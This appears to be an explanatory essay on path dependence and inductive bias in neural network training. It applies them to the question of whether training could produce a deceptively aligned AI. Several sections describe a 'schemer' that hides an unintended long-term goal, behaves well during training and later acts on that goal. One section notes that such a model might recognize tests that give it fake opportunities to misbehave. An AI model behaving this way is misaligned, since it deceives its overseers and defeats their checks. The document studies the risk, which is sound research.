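A similar objection applies to training, because gradient descent lowers the current loss and has no term for how quickly the network will learn later. In the two-layer linear network, the kernel changes in a way that speeds up learning, but only because each step improves the current fit. The kernel can still change more freely than a mutation bias, because every step can adjust all the weights it depends on. A genome can change its mutation bias only through particular mechanisms, such as the loss of a repair gene or changes to the six silent letters around the *Pseudomonas* hotspot.

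## Can the solution be predicted before training?

Suppose a developer trains the same network on the same data 100 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Path dependence is low if the 100 networks respond to new inputs in nearly the same way, and high if their responses differ widely. Hubinger (2022) uses this distinction in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* to ask whether training could produce a model that only appears to share its designers' goals.

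If path dependence is low, a correct ranking of solutions by simplicity or volume is enough to predict the outcome. If it is high, the developer also needs to know what the network learns first and how that affects what it learns next. Hubinger treats these as two ends of a scale and leans slightly towards the low end. Trial runs allow some forecasting even when path dependence is high. If 30 of 100 runs end at a particular solution, the next run has about a 30% chance of doing the same. But few developers could afford 100 trial runs of a large model.

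### Same test score, different rules

In 2020, Thomas McCoy and others fine-tuned BERT, a language model pre-trained by Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested pairs such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge", which share all their words although neither follows from the other. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs.

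The training data contained few sentence pairs on which a rule based on shared words and a rule based on grammar disagree, so both rules fitted the data about equally well. Chance events in training then had a large effect on how the network treated such pairs, which the ordinary test would not have revealed. This is good evidence that fine-tuning is highly path dependent, at least where the data leave the choice of rule open.

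Runs can also differ in how they compute the same answers. Ziqian Zhong and others found in 2023 that small networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add 4 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, one algorithm adds their angles, 120° and 150°, and gets 270°, the position of 9. The other finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies at 135°, and doubles that angle. Small changes to the network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned.

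Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the networks eventually arrive at the exact rule. Zhong's result limits this evidence, since networks that agree on the rule may still compute it differently. Late generalization also doesn't always happen. In a roundup of papers on inductive bias, Quintin Pope reports checking a task from Shah and colleagues in which networks rely on a noisy linear feature. The networks did not suddenly switch to the better feature, even after 2.5 million training steps with weight decay.

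Hubinger also cites the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and random sampling produce similar functions. As explained earlier, the two agreed mainly on which images are hard, so the finding is weak evidence about cases like the BERT experiment, where networks with the same ordinary test score follow different rules.

### How long the starting point matters

Das and colleagues studied how the influence of initialization persists in more than 6,250 training runs. Their estimate of how quickly SGD loses the influence of its starting point, described earlier, depends only on the learning rates, the batch size and the number of steps, so a developer can calculate it before a run. The table compares this estimate with the spread in ResNet-9's test accuracy between different scales of initial weights. The estimates leave out the gradual lowering of the learning rate during each run.

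| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Epochs | Estimate | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the estimate rises, even though the runs differ in batch size, learning rate and length.

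Weight decay works on a different timescale, as a network that multiplies its input by a × b illustrates. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. If the correct multiplier is 1, training from (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), while training from (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Weight decay of strength λ shrinks a² − b² by a factor of e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates. About 15% of the original difference remains when λt is 0.94, and almost none remains when λt is 4.7. In ResNet-9 with a batch size of 128, training with λt = 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, while training with λt = 4.7 left a spread of less than one point.

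From these results, Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training rather than from the untrained network. The experiment is a weak test of that claim because their networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's output so that multiplying the layer's weights by a constant has no effect on the result. Changing the initial scale therefore mostly changes how much each training step affects the network, rather than which functions it starts from. They also averaged over ten random seeds at each scale, so a spread of zero doesn't mean that individual runs make the same errors.

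Work on language models suggests that average behaviour is fairly reproducible. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and others compared 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was generally consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. Finlay Fehlauer and others measured the KL divergence between models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then moved apart. Larger models later converged again, but the smallest did not. Predictions agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

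Some trace of the starting point can remain after training. In 2026, Yao Tong and others reported a method that identifies the seed from which a language model was trained, though a detectable trace need not affect anything a user would notice. These studies mostly concern small models and next-word prediction, so they don't show whether larger models would also agree on rare decisions or on goals.

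### A model that hides its goal

Hubinger's argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model has a long-term goal its designers did not intend and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. Hubinger assumes training so varied that any successful model must fully understand what its designers want. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly in training:

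- An internally aligned model has the designers' goal as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the designers want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else but behaves well for strategic reasons.

Since the three behave identically on the training data, inductive bias has to decide between them.

In the high path dependence case, a model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end. To become internally aligned, it has to perfect these substitutes before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because improving the substitutes brings diminishing gains while learning about the world remains useful. To become corrigibly aligned, the model needs an accurate idea of whose wishes count and how to interpret them, which also takes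 many corrections.

Hubinger argues that a model needs only one short change to become deceptive, which is to extend an existing goal into the far future. Because the model can plan, it then behaves well in training as a means to that long-term goal. After that, training puts little pressure on the goal to change, since almost any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour.

The argument depends on that change being small in the network's weights and improving performance from the start. A change that is short to describe can still be hard for gradient descent to find, as the product of six inputs was. If a partly formed long-term goal doesn't improve performance, training has no gradient towards the fully formed one. Hubinger gives no measurements of this step.

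For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much code it takes to describe each model. All three kinds need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their goals. The designers' goal may take a lot of code, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The deceptive model therefore takes the least code once the designers' goal is complex enough.

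A bias toward speed favours the other two kinds of model over a deceptive one, because a deceptive model has to work out why behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this bias helps much. In a language-model experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test loss, which suggests that a strong preference for little computation generalizes badly. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of how much reasoning a model does, so the experiment doesn't show how a few extra steps of planning would affect which model training produces.

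### Counting possible goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates arguments about the path of training from arguments that compare only the final models. The counting argument is of the second kind. Many different goals would motivate a model to scheme, but few would lead it to behave well without scheming, so a schemer seems more likely. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer deserve substantial weight unless we have evidence that training avoids them. The simplicity argument rests on a stronger claim, that training favours simple goals and that schemers can have simpler goals than other models.

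Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function that gets the 992 problems right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining problems. Only one of these functions is correct on every problem, and almost all the rest do no better than guessing, yet trained networks generalize.

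Networks can also represent solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and others, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-class test, while networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. This rules out the premise that training is equally likely to reach any function that fits the data. It doesn't directly show whether training is more likely to produce an honest model or a schemer, since both would do well on the test.

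What counts as uniform is also unclear. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Each method seems reasonable, so we can't answer the question without knowing how the chord is chosen. Likewise, we can't get probabilities from a list of possible goals without knowing how training selects among them.

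Defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant to count functions. Hubinger counts programs, many of which compute the same function because some of their bits have no effect. Suppose all programs are 40 bits long. A general rule that takes 10 bits leaves 30 free, so about a billion programs compute it. A memorizing rule that takes 30 bits leaves only 10 free, so about 1,000 programs compute it, and 1,000 such rules account for about a million programs in total. A random program is then about 1,000 times as likely to compute the general rule as to compute a memorizing one, even though there are 1,000 memorizing rules.

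Counting programs answers the parody because it correctly predicts generalization. But it also makes the case for scheming depend on program lengths that nobody knows. Suppose the designers' goal takes 30 bits to specify and each unwanted goal takes 20, plus 15 for the machinery of deception. Each unwanted goal is then 32 times less likely than the intended one, so together they are more likely only if there are more than 32 of them. If the machinery takes 30 bits, there would have to be more than a million.

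Hubinger expects scheming to require little extra machinery, because any capable model must already be able to plan. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes similarly argues that although random networks can't deceive anyone, arguments about advanced AI start from the assumption that training has already produced a model with the necessary abilities. The remaining question is which goal those abilities serve. The disagreement then depends on whether a model that can scheme needs anything more than a suitable long-term goal to do so.

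Belrose also rejects program length as a measure for neural networks. On this view, the relevant kind of simplicity comes from the distribution of functions that random initial weights produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that this distribution can at least be measured in small networks. But Peleg and Hein found that SGD could generalize much better than random sampling, so the distribution before training isn't a complete measure.

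Carlsmith answers the parody with an analogy to a man choosing a restaurant. If the city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes, we can reasonably guess that he went to a Chinese one. If we then learn that he chose golf over far more numerous cinemas, we can conclude that he doesn't choose leisure activities by number, but we still don't know what he likes to eat. Similarly, SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes SGD avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers.

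Belrose and Pope suggest two biases that might steer training away from scheming. Scheming seems to need long chains of reasoning, which are hard for shallow networks, and networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a real opportunity. Neither argument is decisive, because a language model can reason over many written steps and its behaviour can change sharply with a single word in the prompt. Pope himself writes in his roundup that it is very hard to express concepts such as deception in terms of a network's frequency bias.

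An experiment with the coin game is relevant to a different premise, that varied training data leave the goal undecided. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right, but placing it at random in a few percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agents could have learned a strange rule that covered just those episodes, but they didn't. Although this is encouraging for ordinary misgeneralization, it doesn't apply to Hubinger's case, because these agents can't reason about their own training and so have no reason to pretend to have the intended goal.

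Estimates of the probability of scheming differ widely. Carlsmith put it at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AI capable of scheming. Belrose and Pope suggest a chance of 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems. Their criticism defeats the naive counting argument for scheming, but the failure of that argument isn't evidence that scheming is rare. An estimate as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence about the bias of training, and the evidence they give is too indirect.

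### Human evolution as evidence

People who expect AI to acquire unwanted goals often point to human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet humans use contraception and care about many things besides having descendants. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says they rely on this analogy to support the claim that AI will have preferences very different from ours.

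Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between evolution and AI development fails because evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns from experience. At two updates per second, a brain makes more than a billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the gene pool once. When a person dies, everything they learned disappears except what culture has passed on. AI developers instead apply most of their computing power directly to the weights that produce the model's behaviour.

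Pope also argues that the comparison between ancestral and modern humans is misleading. Goal misgeneralization happens within a single trained system, but each modern brain starts afresh and learns from modern experiences. The two populations are therefore more like separate training runs on different data, and their different behaviour isn't evidence of how a single trained model will generalize.

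The best reply is to make a weaker claim. Human evolution still shows that optimizing for one outcome can produce minds that want something else, but not how often this happens or how large the difference will be. Pope's two-level account explains why the difference is so large in humans. It doesn't show that one-level training is safe, since the agent that kept collecting useless keys learned the wrong goal without a second level.

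Learning within a lifetime, which Pope considers a better comparison, isn't entirely reassuring either. Hubinger notes that people sometimes act strategically towards their own reward systems, for example by taking antidepressants to change how their brains work. This shows that a learner can form views about the process that trains it, though the example is loose, since a patient who takes medicine isn't deceiving anyone.

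Pope's objection seems right that human history can't predict the size of the mismatch for AI. The objection would be weaker if developers built systems that do most of their learning after training and pass the results on. Pope considers AI that repeatedly refines its own training data riskier than AI that only helps with research, because feedback could lead it away from human values. The previous section's comparison between mutation bias and training doesn't depend on this dispute, since it concerned how variants arise, not what humans want.

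### What a forecast would need

To predict which solution training will reach, a developer needs a way to compute how reachable each solution is before the run. This measure has to account for the network, the data, the optimizer, the starting weights and the training budget, because changing any of them can change the outcome. A measure based only on simplicity leaves out most of these factors, including the optimizer, which determined the outcome in the routing task.

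The measure must also apply to the solutions people care about. Pope's roundup describes the neural tangent kernel as a partial success because it can rank tasks by how easily a network will learn them, even when it predicts the network's overall performance badly. But at initialization it ranks patterns such as slow and fast waves, and nobody knows how to relate those patterns to honesty or a desire for power. Pope suggests studying the kernels of pre-trained language models, where training may already have made meaningful behaviours easier to learn, but had found no paper that tried this.

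Finally, researchers need to test the measure on outcomes they don't yet know. Das and colleagues' estimate can be computed in advance, but they used it to organize results they already had. It also predicts whether the starting scale will matter, not which solution training will reach. Marty and colleagues came closer when they calculated the sample size at which a network would switch features, though they first had to train networks on each feature separately. Emergent misalignment surprised experts, and a theory came after the result.

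A test for deceptive alignment is harder to design, because all the candidate solutions behave well in training. Developers could give models fake opportunities to misbehave and see which ones take them. Hubinger expects this to catch some early examples, but to stop working once models can recognize the test. A useful first step would be for researchers to train models on tasks that two known solutions fit equally well, where they can tell afterwards which one each model learned. They could publish their predictions before training, then vary the optimizer, the data and the starting model to see where the predictions fail.
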